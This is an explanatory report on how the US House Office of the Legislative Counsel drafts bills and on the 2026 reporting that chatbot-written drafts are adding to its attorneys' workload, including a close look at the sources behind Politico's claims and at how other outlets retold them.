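# AI-Drafted Bills and the US House Office of the Legislative Counsel in 2026

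## How the House's drafting office turns an idea into a bill

The Office of the Legislative Counsel is a nonpartisan staff of lawyers who turn the policy ideas of members of the US House of Representatives into the text of bills. Members don't have to use it, but nearly all of them do, so its attorneys have worked on most of the legislation that the House debates. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises an August 2026 report by the news organisation Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were writing bills with the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, and that the office could not keep up with checking them. These ready-made drafts can add to the office's work because of how it handles an ordinary request.

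The office began as an experiment in 1916, when Middleton Beaman, a law professor at Columbia University, started helping the Committee on Ways and Means, which writes the House's tax bills. The House liked the results and made Beaman its Legislative Counsel under the Revenue Act of 1918. According to the reference site Budget Counsel, the office worked mostly on tax at first and expanded over the following decades into every area of federal law. The Senate's own drafting office, the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel, dates from 1919.

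Congress chartered the House office in 1970, in a law now in title 2 of the U.S. Code. The office exists to help the House reach a "clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies". Its attorneys may not argue for or against a bill, except when a proposal directly affects the office's functions and the Speaker or a committee asks for comment. The Speaker appoints the Legislative Counsel without regard to party. Two lesser provisions probably matter more now than they did in 1970. Members may ask for advice on drafts "prepared by others", so work on other people's text has been part of the job for over fifty years. The Legislative Counsel may also, with the Speaker's approval, limit the share of the office's resources that goes to any one member.

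Attorneys in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel owe members the confidentiality that a private lawyer owes a client. In a description of its work that was online in 2009, the office promised not to reveal even that a request existed unless the member agreed. It could hardly operate without that confidentiality, since an attorney who writes a bill for a committee routinely goes on to write floor amendments for members on every side of it. The office does not serve the public directly. Its current home page refers people with ideas for a law to their representative, and a lobbying firm or charity that already has a draft also needs a congressional office to bring it to the attorneys.

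### The life of a request

Members and committees send the office requests for bills, amendments and revisions. The idea behind a request can come from anyone. For example, a staffer might email the office that a member wants to help volunteer fire departments replace old equipment. The email might contain two sentences of explanation or forty pages of proposed text.

The office first works out how much legal review the client wants. Warren Burke, the Legislative Counsel, told House appropriators in April 2025 that sorting requests this way early speeds up the whole process (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). The request then goes to an attorney who knows the relevant area of law. Attorneys work in subject teams, and many of them serve a particular committee as a kind of shared staff. This builds expertise but also creates queues. Burke gave the example of a health finance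 team whose backlog of members' bills grows while it is busy with a committee session.

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), which its attorneys revised in June, puts the problem first, then the policy that would solve it, then the text. For the fire departments, the attorney would next ask who qualifies, whether a programme for the states also covers the territories and the District of Columbia, and which federal agency runs it, or whether the states do. The attorney would also ask whether a department that spends the money on something else loses future grants, pays a civil penalty or faces prosecution, and whether the programme starts on the day the bill becomes law or the agency needs time to prepare.

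Some requests turn out not to need a new law. An existing statute or regulation may already do what the member wants, or the member may do better to press an agency to enforce the law differently. Other policies are too vague to state, impossible to enforce or unconstitutional. If an attorney finds this out in a conversation, no one has to spend time on a draft.

If a bill is still needed, the attorney decides how it should fit with existing law. A freestanding bill makes a new statute, while an amending bill inserts, removes or replaces words in an old one and must identify those words exactly. Text added to an existing statute comes under that statute's definitions, enforcement provisions and rules of construction, which someone reading only the new text would not notice. A permanent grant programme might fit well in an existing fire safety law, but a two-year trial might be better in a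 freestanding bill, so that it doesn't clutter the existing law after it expires.

The attorney then drafts the bill, usually putting the general rule first, followed by exceptions, special rules and transitional rules, with definitions and any effective date towards the end. The office's drafting guide recommends "A driver may not run a red light" over "Drivers may not run red lights", because the plural leaves it arguable whether one driver at one light has broken the law. A general rule of interpretation in the US Code would settle that case anyway, but the singular makes the sentence clear without it.

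The draft goes back to the staffer, who may find that it does not do what the member meant, or that the idea itself was not thought through. Several versions can follow. Ballou (2020), then Legislative Counsel, told appropriators that the finished product should reflect the member's policy objectives accurately, have the legal force to carry them out, and be clear. Burke described joint drafting sessions as the main way the office teaches congressional staff to understand and explain legislation, and regretted that heavy workload leaves too little time for them. Many drafts are never introduced; by Burke's figures, the office prepared almost three bills in 2023 and 2024 for every one that members introduced.

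Introduction is quick. *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023), a guide for members and their staff from the Congressional Research Service, the research agency in the Library of Congress, describes the steps. The sponsor signs the bill and either drops it in the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, or sends it to the Clerk of the House electronically. The sponsor must attach a statement naming Congress's constitutional authority to pass such a law; in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), members also had to state the bill's single subject. The Clerk checks that the statements are there but does not judge their content. The bill gets a number, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, almost always on the advice of the House Parliamentarian.

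Once a bill is introduced, the sponsor can no longer edit its text. Even a cosmetic correction requires an amendment in committee or on the floor, or a new bill. Before introduction, the sponsor can fix a wrong definition by emailing the office for a revised draft.

### Text that skips legal review

House rules don't require members to use the office. The Congressional Research Service said so in 2023, while calling use of the office "nearly universal", and the office had long told members the same. A member may introduce text written by a staffer, an agency or a trade association, and the Clerk's staff won't ask whether a lawyer has read it. A sponsor who wants to show some distance from such a bill can choose to add "by request" after their name.

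Using the office does not guarantee a legal review either. Since about 2025, clients with their own text have been able to choose a formatting-only track, in which the office formats the text without reviewing its legal content. Large bills at the end of a session have also gone without a thorough legal review. One former government lawyer described staff from several congressional offices writing sections of a huge bill while the drafting attorneys gave the result "a cursory look".

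That recollection comes from *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting* (Oei and Osofsky, 2019), which draws on interviews with 26 government lawyers whose experience of tax legislation spanned four decades. The paper is also the best account of how differently the work was once done.

### When policy came before text

Until the mid-1990s, the Ways and Means Committee marked up tax bills "conceptually". In a markup, a committee debates a proposal and changes it. In these conceptual markups, members settled the policy without statutory text in front of them, and professional staff then met in a drafting room to write the bill. Ward Hussey, who joined the office in 1946, later led it and retired in 1989, took part in these drafting sessions.

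Hussey asked them why they had chosen one rule over another and what it would do to the rest of the tax code. He pressed hardest on the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, Congress's nonpartisan tax experts. He and his deputy, John Buckley, wrote the text only once he was satisfied. Others in the room could point out problems with the language, but Hussey decided its form, and one interviewee recalled him throwing people out for overstepping. Several interviewees could not imagine him accepting a draft from a lobbyist, or even from a member's office, as a starting point, and guessed that he would have torn it up.

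The interviews suggest that drafters sometimes make policy choices themselves. When Congress wanted a tax credit for rehabilitating buildings, Hussey or Buckley came up with a test for what counted as rehabilitation, which was that the owner had to keep three walls. One interviewee thought the test was arbitrary in a way but also a stroke of genius, because it turned a vague idea into a rule the government could enforce. It was still a policy choice that no member had made. The office is better described as refusing to take sides than as having no influence, and the drafters' questioning matters because it makes such choices visible before they become part of the bill.

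Bill Archer, who chaired Ways and Means in the mid-1990s, changed the order by requiring actual legislative language before a markup. Some of Oei and Osofsky's interviewees thought this made the process longer and more tedious. Staff now had to settle wording before members had given them guidance, and with more to write, they turned to lobbyists for help. Control over the text also loosened as members' offices got involved earlier, drafters reused language from old bills, and lobbyists offered text that a member might then promote. Several interviewees said nobody took language that obviously came from lobbyists too seriously, though one valued what lobbyists knew about their industries. By nearly all accounts, members still did not read the text.

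The evidence for this is limited to what a small group of specialists in one field of law remember about a man they plainly admired. The old sequence also wasn't strict even in its heyday, since staff drafted parts of the 1986 tax reform in the middle of the night while the markup was still running. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*, an August 2026 post that connects this history to Politico's report, adds an earlier example from a 2023 article by the tax scholar George Yin. Around the Second World War, tax bills became strings of small amendments that only an expert could follow, and expert staff wrote committee reports alongside them so that members could understand what they were deciding. Text and policy developed together then too, with the help of people who understood both.

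*Crafting Structural Tax Legislation in a Highly Polarized Congress* (Yin 2018) offers reasons why that expertise declined. It looks at bills that only keep existing tax rules working, which demand close knowledge of how the rules interact and win little attention for anyone who works on them. Over the same decades, the parties moved apart, which made compromise harder and time spent on legislation less productive. Campaigns also became more expensive, with House incumbents in competitive races spending about five times as much in 2014 as in 1974, after inflation. Members therefore had strong incentives to spend their time on other things. According to TaxProf Blog's account of Yin's findings, committees, especially Ways and Means, lost staff after Republicans won the House in 1994, and the Joint Committee's experts did more revenue estimating and less shaping of legislation.

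The post suggests that AI-drafted bills may be the end point of this long loss of skill. That interpretation rests on tax law, where the old system was unusually strong. But it seems right that by the time chatbots arrived, the House had been used for about thirty years to seeing text before anyone had finished thinking about the policy.

### What a chatbot does with the same idea

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers. A company adjusts these numbers by running the model on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. Further training makes the model follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful. To write, the model calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given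 the request and everything written so far. The program picks one, adds it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Statutes and bills are public and highly regular, so a model can fluently reproduce their numbered sections, definitions and effective dates. But a draft that looks right may still cite a provision that doesn't exist or use a term that doesn't have the meaning the sponsor wants. Current chatbots can search the web and read documents that a user supplies, so they can check a draft against current law if they find and use the right version.

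The larger difference from the office's procedure is that a chatbot may not ask questions before it drafts. Told only that a member wants to help volunteer fire departments, it can produce a whole bill within minutes, including an agency to run the programme, a definition of who qualifies and a starting date, none of which the member has considered. It can also ask the staffer about these first, if the staffer tells it to. TaxProf Blog sees some hope in using a chatbot this way to do part of what happened in Hussey's drafting room, but expects that designing such a process and persuading lawmakers to follow it will be the hard part.

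## What Politico reported and what the report rests on

Politico published Owen Dahlkamp's report on Monday 17 August 2026, and much of the later press coverage of AI-drafted text at the office is based on it. Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026) quotes the report's opening paragraphs. Jeff Charles wrote that article for the conservative site Townhall, and the talk-radio station WCBM republished it. The officials told Dahlkamp that AI produces so much text so quickly that the office's lawyers have to spend "significantly more time reviewing and rewriting the proposals". Dahlkamp added that mistakes in many of the drafts could delay bills and lead to lawsuits over wrong citations and definitions. Several people spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to speak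 on the record.

The main claims came from different people, most of whom The Next Web identifies in its longer account.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| AI-drafted text is costing the office's lawyers significantly more time | Eight current and former officials |
| Repairing an AI-drafted bill takes longer than writing it from scratch | One person who has advised "office staff" on the technology |
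| AI use is becoming routine in the House | Four congressional staffers involved in drafting |
| People who use AI tend not to talk about it | One staffer |
| People who draft with AI no longer learn the issue as deeply | One unnamed person |
| AI will miss fine legal distinctions, such as a tax credit versus a grant | Wade Ballou, former Legislative Counsel |
| Wrong citations will put thousands of "bugs" into the law | Ari Hershowitz, lawyer and technologist |
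| AI can't draft a bill that you would want to enact | Daniel Schuman, American Governance Institute |
| The office's attorneys can't use the commercial AI that their clients use | Charlotte Lee, Granicus |
| Requests rose 72 percent at the start of the 119th Congress | Burke's April 2025 testimony |

### Who was in a position to know

The eight officials and the four staffers may overlap, since staffers who draft bills routinely work with the office. Some of the named people could also be among the eight. Adding the numbers together would probably count some people twice.

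The four staffers are well placed to describe how their colleagues use chatbots, but each sees only one or two offices firsthand, and four is a small number in a workforce of thousands. Other reporting makes their account more plausible. Four days before Politico's story, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post article that described hundreds of congressional offices setting their own AI practices and Senator Tommy Tuberville asking ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. Chatbots are clearly in use on Capitol Hill, but staffers in members' offices see little of the drafting attorneys' work, so their account is weaker evidence of how much work chatbots create for those attorneys.

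The attorneys who repair the drafts would know best, but nobody named in the report currently works as one. Some of the eight anonymous officials might, since "work with the office" could describe an attorney there or a staffer who emails one. Burke declined to comment. Confidentiality would have prevented Burke from discussing any member's draft, but probably not from giving a total.

Ballou comes closest among the named sources. He led the office until 2024, only about two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He knows very well what drafting demands, but probably knows less about what has reached the office since he left. His best-known line in the report, that AI "is going to miss those nuances", is a prediction. He also told Politico that AI could help lawmakers process information but could not replace the art of drafting.

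Hershowitz has worked with the office on bringing technology into the legislative process. Lee works for Granicus, a company that sells software to governments, and helped design the Comparative Print Suite, the House software that shows how a bill would change existing law. Lee called it "a complete incongruency" that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office's attorneys can't use commercial products. That seems a little too strong, since Burke had told Congress in March 2026 that a group of the office's staff was evaluating Microsoft Copilot. Hershowitz expected the volume of work to get much worse, saying a problem "already at 10" would be multiplied by 100. He almost certainly didn't mean this as a literal forecast of requests. Both may have a professional interest in the House using more and better software, though that doesn't make them wrong about bad citations.

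Schuman, whose nonprofit institute helps modernise government technology, made the broadest claim. He told Politico that AI is good for many things but "not capable" of drafting legislation fit to enact. He does not specify a model, prompt or test in the quotation. His claim could be true of a chatbot that answers from memory but not of one that checks each citation against the current U.S. Code.

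The other three people named gave Politico opinions about the office and responsibility, but no evidence about drafts. Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising legislatures, said that talking about Congress's ability to legislate means talking about this office. Representatives Joe Morelle and Norma Torres sit on the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the House's internal operations. Morelle said AI cannot replace the office's professionals, and Torres said members and their staff are responsible for what they introduce and cannot hand that responsibility to a chatbot.

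The remaining evidence is in documents. The 72 percent rise covers only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, and Burke did not attribute it to AI. The testimony mentions AI once, as something the office was working with others in the House to understand better. The other public document is a June 2026 amendment summary in which Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff left a trace of Claude. The summary is good evidence that one office used a chatbot on legislative material, but Luna said that nobody had used AI to write the amendment itself.

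### Longer than drafting from scratch

The report's most quoted claim is that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than its attorneys would need to write the same bill from scratch. WCBM's excerpt shows that the claim came from one person, whom Politico described as someone "who has advised office staff on the technology".

That description is ambiguous. The Next Web took "office staff" to mean the staff of the Office of the Legislative Counsel. Tom Boggioni's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (Raw Story, 2026) instead describes a person who advises congressional offices. An adviser to the drafting attorneys has probably heard them complain about particular drafts and may have watched them work, while an adviser to members' offices may be passing on what a staffer heard from an attorney. In either case, the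 adviser is most likely reporting other people's experience.

The adviser's claim is also much stronger than what the eight officials said, because it is true only if repairing a chatbot's draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch. Suppose an attorney needs ten hours to write a bill, five to repair a lobbyist's draft of it, and eight to repair a chatbot's draft. The officials would be right that AI takes more of the attorney's time, but the adviser would be wrong.

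This is possible but needs explaining, because an attorney who can write a bill in ten hours could set a hopeless draft aside and start again from the member's idea. If repairs really do take longer than that, something must be stopping attorneys from starting over. The client might be attached to the wording, or the attorney might have to work through the whole text to find out what the idea was. In the quoted remark, the adviser blames the errors that AI tools make and does not say why attorneys wouldn't start over.

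### How other outlets retold it

The Next Web attributes the claim correctly in the body of its article, but the summary under its headline states it as a fact about the office, without a source. The Swedish article *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* (Staunstrup, 2026) does the same. Someone who reads only the top of either page would think Politico had established how the lawyers spend their time.

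Other writers changed who had said it. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’: AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* attributes the line to one of the anonymous congressional staffers. 凤凰网's *美媒：AI撰写的立法提案涌入美国国会，错误百出* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site Guancha on the Phoenix portal, attributes it to "an official". Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* replaces the one adviser with "Politico's sources". NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*, from the English edition of a Ukrainian outlet, also cites several sources and adds that lawyers "frequently" spend longer on repairs. Staunstrup's text adds "in many cases", which seems to come from Politico's separate claim about how often the drafts contain mistakes.

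The claim did not consistently get stronger over time. Five days after the report, TaxProf Blog wrote that repair "perhaps" takes longer than drafting from scratch, more cautious wording than in most of the coverage from the first two days. Pitsuriak's *In the US, congressmen are massively using artificial intelligence to generate bills* also kept to a single source for the claim, but Politico's reporting does not support the "massively" in the headline.

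The claim about drafters' understanding changed in a similar way. One person told Politico that people who no longer write the text themselves don't learn the issue as deeply. Pitsuriak's version adds that whoever brings in a draft often can't explain what it should achieve. The Chinese account says this of "many" congressional staff, and NV applies the problem to lawmakers' understanding of their own proposals. A member being unable to explain their own bill would be more serious than the old problem of staffers who can't explain a lobbyist's draft. The evidence for either is one or two anonymous remarks.

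Some of the changes are plain mistakes:

- NV attributes Torres's remark about chatbots to the US Department of Justice. Its quotation from Schuman is also worded differently from the original, which suggests that the article went from English into another language and back.
- Engadget presents the Comparative Print Suite as something a working group developed to cope with AI-drafted bills. The House introduced it in 2022, before these drafts were a problem.
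- Gizmodo stretches the 72 percent from 60 days to the whole of 2025. It also has the adviser blaming people outside Congress for going to Claude or ChatGPT, when Politico's sentence was about congressional staffers as well as outside groups.
- A photo caption in Staunstrup's article tells readers that more and more bills from Congress have AI as their author, which Politico had not shown for a single bill.

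None of these outlets appears to have interviewed anyone new about the office's work, so their agreement adds no evidence for the central claim, though a reader who saw it in five places might reasonably become more confident in it.

### What the report did not establish

Nobody has published a count of AI-drafted requests. Burke's 2025 testimony gives figures for requests, bills and amendments, but no separate figure for chatbot text. Counting AI-drafted requests would be hard if people keep quiet about using AI, as one staffer told Politico they do. "Flood" and "many" are therefore impressions. They may be accurate, since an attorney who reads drafts all day will notice a change, but they don't show whether AI wrote a twentieth of the incoming text or half of it.

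There is no timed comparison either. A useful one would record the hours attorneys spend on AI-drafted text, on outside drafts written by people, and on similar bills they write themselves. Without data on the outside drafts written by people, it is hard to know how much of the trouble comes from AI. Burke testified in March 2026 that the office found outside drafts slow to work with, whoever or whatever wrote them.

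The harm to enacted law is still a prediction. People expect the lawsuits and the thousands of bugs, but Politico's report documents no case of either. Politico reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. That does not rule out a bill with a dozen AI-drafted sections, and unlabelled AI text is difficult to identify afterwards.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no correction to Politico's report and no follow-up giving a count or a timing. The claim that AI is adding to the attorneys' work rests mainly on the eight officials, who had dealt directly with the office and broadly agreed. The claim that repairing a draft takes longer than starting again still rests on one anonymous adviser.

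## Who writes bill text with chatbots and how it reaches the office

A staffer in a congressional office can write a bill with a chatbot and email it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel. A lobbying firm or charity can write one the same way, but has to persuade a staffer to send it. The staffer may rewrite the group's draft before sending it, perhaps with another chatbot, so the Office's attorneys may not know who wrote the text or whether a chatbot did.

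### From one resolution to routine use

On 26 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced what he called the first federal legislation written by AI. His office published the prompt with the text in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Lieu had told ChatGPT to write, as Lieu, a "comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". The resolution has four clauses of reasons and one sentence of support, and Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023) puts its length at 168 words. TIME reported that Lieu didn't need to edit it.

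A resolution of this kind is about the easiest thing to draft in Congress. It doesn't amend a law, define a term, fund a programme or name an agency, so ChatGPT didn't have to get any citations right. In the same week, Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts read out a one-minute speech by ChatGPT announcing a bill for an AI research partnership with Israel. He credited the chatbot with the speech but not the bill.

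A year later, members were discussing the use of AI to draft text with legal force. The Washington Times (2024) reported on a House hearing at which Representative Morgan Griffith suggested that AI could help members write amendments "almost instantaneously" in committee or on the floor. A House official named Clocker replied that legal counsel were concerned about this use. Griffith answered, "Well I think that's up for the member to decide." House rules let a member introduce text from any source, which supports his view.

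In March 2024 the House banned staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, because the House's cybersecurity office thought its data might leak to outside cloud services (Reuters, *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports*, 2024). Eighteen months later Speaker Mike Johnson announced that staff would get Copilot with extra legal and data protections. The offer covered up to 6,000 one-year licences for a limited number of staff in each office (Axios, *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, 2025). By August 2026 staff were using roughly half of the licences and the House had extended the deal (The Washington Post, *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*).

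Half could reflect weak demand or the recent start. Offices could sign up only from January 2026, and Microsoft's training for staff began in February. Aubrey Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told House appropriators that staff in every training session Wilson had given on Capitol Hill said they felt behind and unsure what they were allowed to do. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, which was asking the House to fund a new office to train staff.

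Some staff also use other chatbots, several of which the House has approved for official work. A former senior Republican staffer told The Washington Post that his office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and that everyone used them however they liked. Zachary Florman, communications director for a California Democrat, used a personal subscription to Google's Gemini to build a bot that summarises bills and lists arguments for and against them. In Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026), Florman calls what is happening in Congress "a slow adoption", though the four staffers who spoke to Politico said AI was becoming routine. The number of Copilot licences doesn't show how routine AI has become, because it leaves out everyone who uses something else, and a person with a licence may only be summarising email.

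Firsthand accounts of staff using AI to write legal text are much rarer than accounts of staff using AI in general. The clearest comes from a Republican aide who told the Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. Many such amendments are short and either move money from one account to another or forbid an agency to spend money on a named purpose. A chatbot has plenty of old examples to imitate, but the amendment still has to change the right line of the bill.

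Most of the other uses that lawmakers and staff described to the Post were tasks like writing speeches, handling press contacts and preparing hearing questions. More than a dozen Democratic senators gave similar answers in NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (2026). The example closest to legal drafting came from Adam Schiff, who used a chatbot to write a living trust for himself and his wife. NOTUS described AI use as more widespread in the House, but its examples there were also speeches and videos, plus a bot that tracks Auchincloss's past positions. So Representative Luna may well be right that "most staff use it" even if only a small minority write bills with it. The staffers who spoke to Politico help draft bills, so their accounts should count for more on this point than general reports of enthusiasm.

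### The Byrd Bot

The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House Republicans, has built its own AI drafting tool, which Jodey Arrington, the chair of the House Budget Committee, called the "Byrd Bot". The group used it to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, which it released on 13 January 2026.

The name "Byrd Bot" comes from the Senate's Byrd Rule. Most major bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, but a procedure called reconciliation lets some budget bills pass with a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, each provision in such a bill must affect the budget, and the effect can't be merely incidental to some other policy aim. In 2025 Republicans lost several provisions from President Trump's tax and spending bill because the Senate parliamentarian judged that they broke the rule. The committee's tool searches documents and generates text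 that is supposed to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

This is a narrower job than drafting bills in general, and the tool can draw on past disputes over the rule. But a provision can satisfy the Byrd Rule and still amend the wrong paragraph of the tax code. Arrington said only that "if" the bot could spot likely challenges, Republicans could prepare better language, and Bloomberg Government reported no test of whether it can. If a committee turned the plan into a bill, the office could receive a large amount of AI-drafted text in a single request, from a client with much more influence than one member's aide.

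### Drafts from outside groups

Lobbyists were giving Congress bill text long before chatbots, but chatbots have widened the range of groups that can produce a draft. A group used to need either a lawyer who knew how to amend federal law or a similar bill to copy. Large trade associations had both. In 2022, a small patients' charity that wanted Medicare to pay for a particular blood test would probably have sent its representative a two-page letter about the patients who go without the test. Now it can send a twelve-page bill for little more than the price of a chatbot subscription. If the first office isn't interested, the charity can draft a shorter version for another the same afternoon.

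Gizmodo compares this with lawsuits, where AI seems to be giving more people the confidence to attempt documents in precise legal language that someone else then has to read. The comparison seems fair, but AI may also help the charity get a hearing that only groups with lawyers got before, and not everyone it competes with is an expert. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might be an improvement on some of them.

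Calo was speaking to the journalist Katie McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, who also looked at products that companies sell for this work:

- Vulcan Technologies, founded in 2025, gathers federal, state and local laws, regulations and court decisions into one system. Users can ask it legal questions or have it generate proposed statutory text with citations.
- FiscalNote's PolicyNote tracks bills, helps users draft them and forecasts what will happen to them.

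A product that looks up current law should avoid some of the mistakes of a chatbot that answers from memory, though it can still attach a real citation to the wrong claim. It's hard to tell how many people use either kind of tool to write bills. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered state agencies to use Vulcan's software to find regulations to cut, not to write bills. FiscalNote says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government but doesn't disclose which bodies use PolicyNote. McQue's article listed the US Department of Education and a South Carolina campaign group among Vulcan's users. Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, replied in a comment that the company worked with neither. He said nobody had contacted the company, while McQue wrote that Vulcan had not responded to a request for comment.

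Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House of Representatives, is more worried about text that never reaches a drafting office. Chatbots, Priestley told McQue, "enable people to think they have a lawyer in their pocket". A lobbyist might give a committee chair AI-drafted text, the chair might put it straight into a bill, and the bill might pass without any lawyer having read it. Priestley had heard this concern from policy staff but did not know of a case where it had happened.

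The same thing could happen in the US House, though probably not often with a whole bill, since nearly all members use the office and committees have their own lawyers. A late amendment seems a bigger risk. AI-drafted text could also go through the office on the formatting-only track and come back looking like the attorneys' work, even though they gave it no legal review.

For ordinary requests, congressional staff largely determine what the attorneys receive. The staffer who gets the charity's bill can ask what it is for and send the attorneys a paragraph about blood tests instead, or, if busy, just forward the attachment. Politico reported that both congressional staffers and outside groups were drafting with chatbots, but nobody has published figures on how much comes from each.

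### Looking for AI in the Congressional Record

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker tried to measure AI use from the text itself. Decker used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check the whole Congressional Record (the official account of what members say and submit) and the full text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses.

Pangram classed about 3 percent of floor speeches as largely AI-written, against 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", the written statements that members add to the Record without delivering them, often to congratulate a constituent or mark an anniversary. The difference makes sense, because few people will read such a tribute closely and a mistake in one has no legal effect. Including speeches written with some AI help almost doubled the apparent use of AI. House members used it more than senators, even after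 Decker allowed for age and for the larger number of written remarks that House members submit.

Decker gives no such percentage for bills in the text, but he did look for effects of AI use. He had Claude rate each document as more liberal or more conservative on five scales, such as economic policy and the role of the federal government, at a total cost of about $30. Claude rated AI-written text as more socially progressive within both parties. The effect was smaller in bills and seemed to come from resolutions, not from legislation that would change the law. Decker also found that members who used AI didn't introduce more bills, after accounting for how many they had introduced before. He concluded that AI was not influencing legislation so far.

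Decker has withdrawn the finding, reported in the first version of the post, that staffers take their AI habits with them when they change offices. AI use was rising everywhere over the same period, so an office that hired someone in 2025 would probably have used more AI afterwards whoever it hired. Decker had meant to control for that trend but hadn't. After correcting the mistake, Decker found no evidence that staffers carry AI use from one office to another. The post's introduction still contains the old claim.

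The percentages are only as reliable as Pangram, which gave Decker a substantial amount of free detection. Decker calls its accuracy exceptional and writes that the company makes a point of having no false positives (human text wrongly labeled as AI). A commenter doubted that any detector could manage that. A few false positives would hardly matter for the written remarks, because they wouldn't turn a small share into 26 percent. They would matter much more for bills. Members introduced about 10,000 bills in the 118th Congress, so if Pangram wrongly flagged one human-written bill in 200, that would be about 50 mistakes. If it also flagged 50 bills that chatbots had written, half of its flags would be wrong. Bills are also full of stock phrases that people copy from older bills and chatbots learn from them, which probably makes human and AI drafts harder to tell apart.

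A more basic problem with using this study to judge Politico's report is that Decker looked at introduced bills, which the office has usually revised or rewritten. An attorney who replaces a chatbot's definitions and citations removes much of what a detector relies on. Most of the office's drafts are also never introduced. Decker could therefore have found no AI text in introduced bills even if chatbots had written half of the drafts that clients sent in.

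### A survey of state legislatures

The other figure people cite comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff. In its 2024 survey, 20 percent of legislative staff said they used AI in their work. A year later, 44 percent did, according to Pluribus News (2025), which cites the news service State Affairs. The newsletter State of the Art repeats the 44 percent figure. Most states had no official policy on how staff could use AI.

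The increase is large, but the question was broad, so someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a hearing counts the same as someone who asks it for a whole bill. Will Clark, who ran the survey for the conference, told The Gazette that staff were using Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for research, tracking and analysing legislation, and early bill drafting. In slides about its 2024 survey, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted by state instead, and reported that staff from at least 8 states were using AI tools and staff from at least 20 were considering them. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it, and the mix of respondents could have changed between the two years.

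State legislatures aren't a very good guide to Congress either, because many of their members have no staff of their own. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation. In Vermont, Priestley was using a chatbot to compare how states protect the personal data they hold when it pointed her to a California law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on the California law. She would rightly count as an AI user in a survey, but it would be odd to call her bill AI-drafted.

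### The number nobody has

None of these figures measures the share of drafts arriving at the office that AI wrote, and the office's request counts don't help much. The Next Web reports, from Burke's March 2026 testimony, that the office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the 119th Congress, 5.7 percent more than in the same part of the 118th. Burke had earlier reported a 72 percent increase for the first 60 days. If both sets of figures count requests in the same way, the office received about 6 percent fewer requests in the next eleven months than in the same months of the 118th, while chatbots improved and more staff gained access to them.

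Chatbots don't appear to have caused a lasting surge in the number of requests, at least up to early 2026. This is compatible with what the officials told Politico, because a staffer who would once have emailed two sentences may now attach twenty pages, and the office would count one request either way. But Burke wrote in the same testimony that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term.

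The drafts clients send the office would be better evidence than any of this. The office upgraded its document system shortly before April 2025 to keep clients' emails and drafts together, but outsiders cannot look through them because the office has a duty of confidentiality.

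## House rules on AI and why drafts arrive unlabelled

No published rule forbids a congressional staffer from having a chatbot write an entire bill and sending it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel without mentioning the chatbot. The House has had an AI policy since 2024, but it mostly concerns data security and who makes the final decisions. Lobbying law doesn't require outside groups to disclose AI use in their drafts either.

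### The House AI policy

The House's AI policy is House Information Technology Policy 8, or HITPOL 8. The Committee on House Administration and the Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the House's technology and other support services, announced it on 19 September 2024 (*CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy*, 2024). The committee had first asked for a policy in August 2023.

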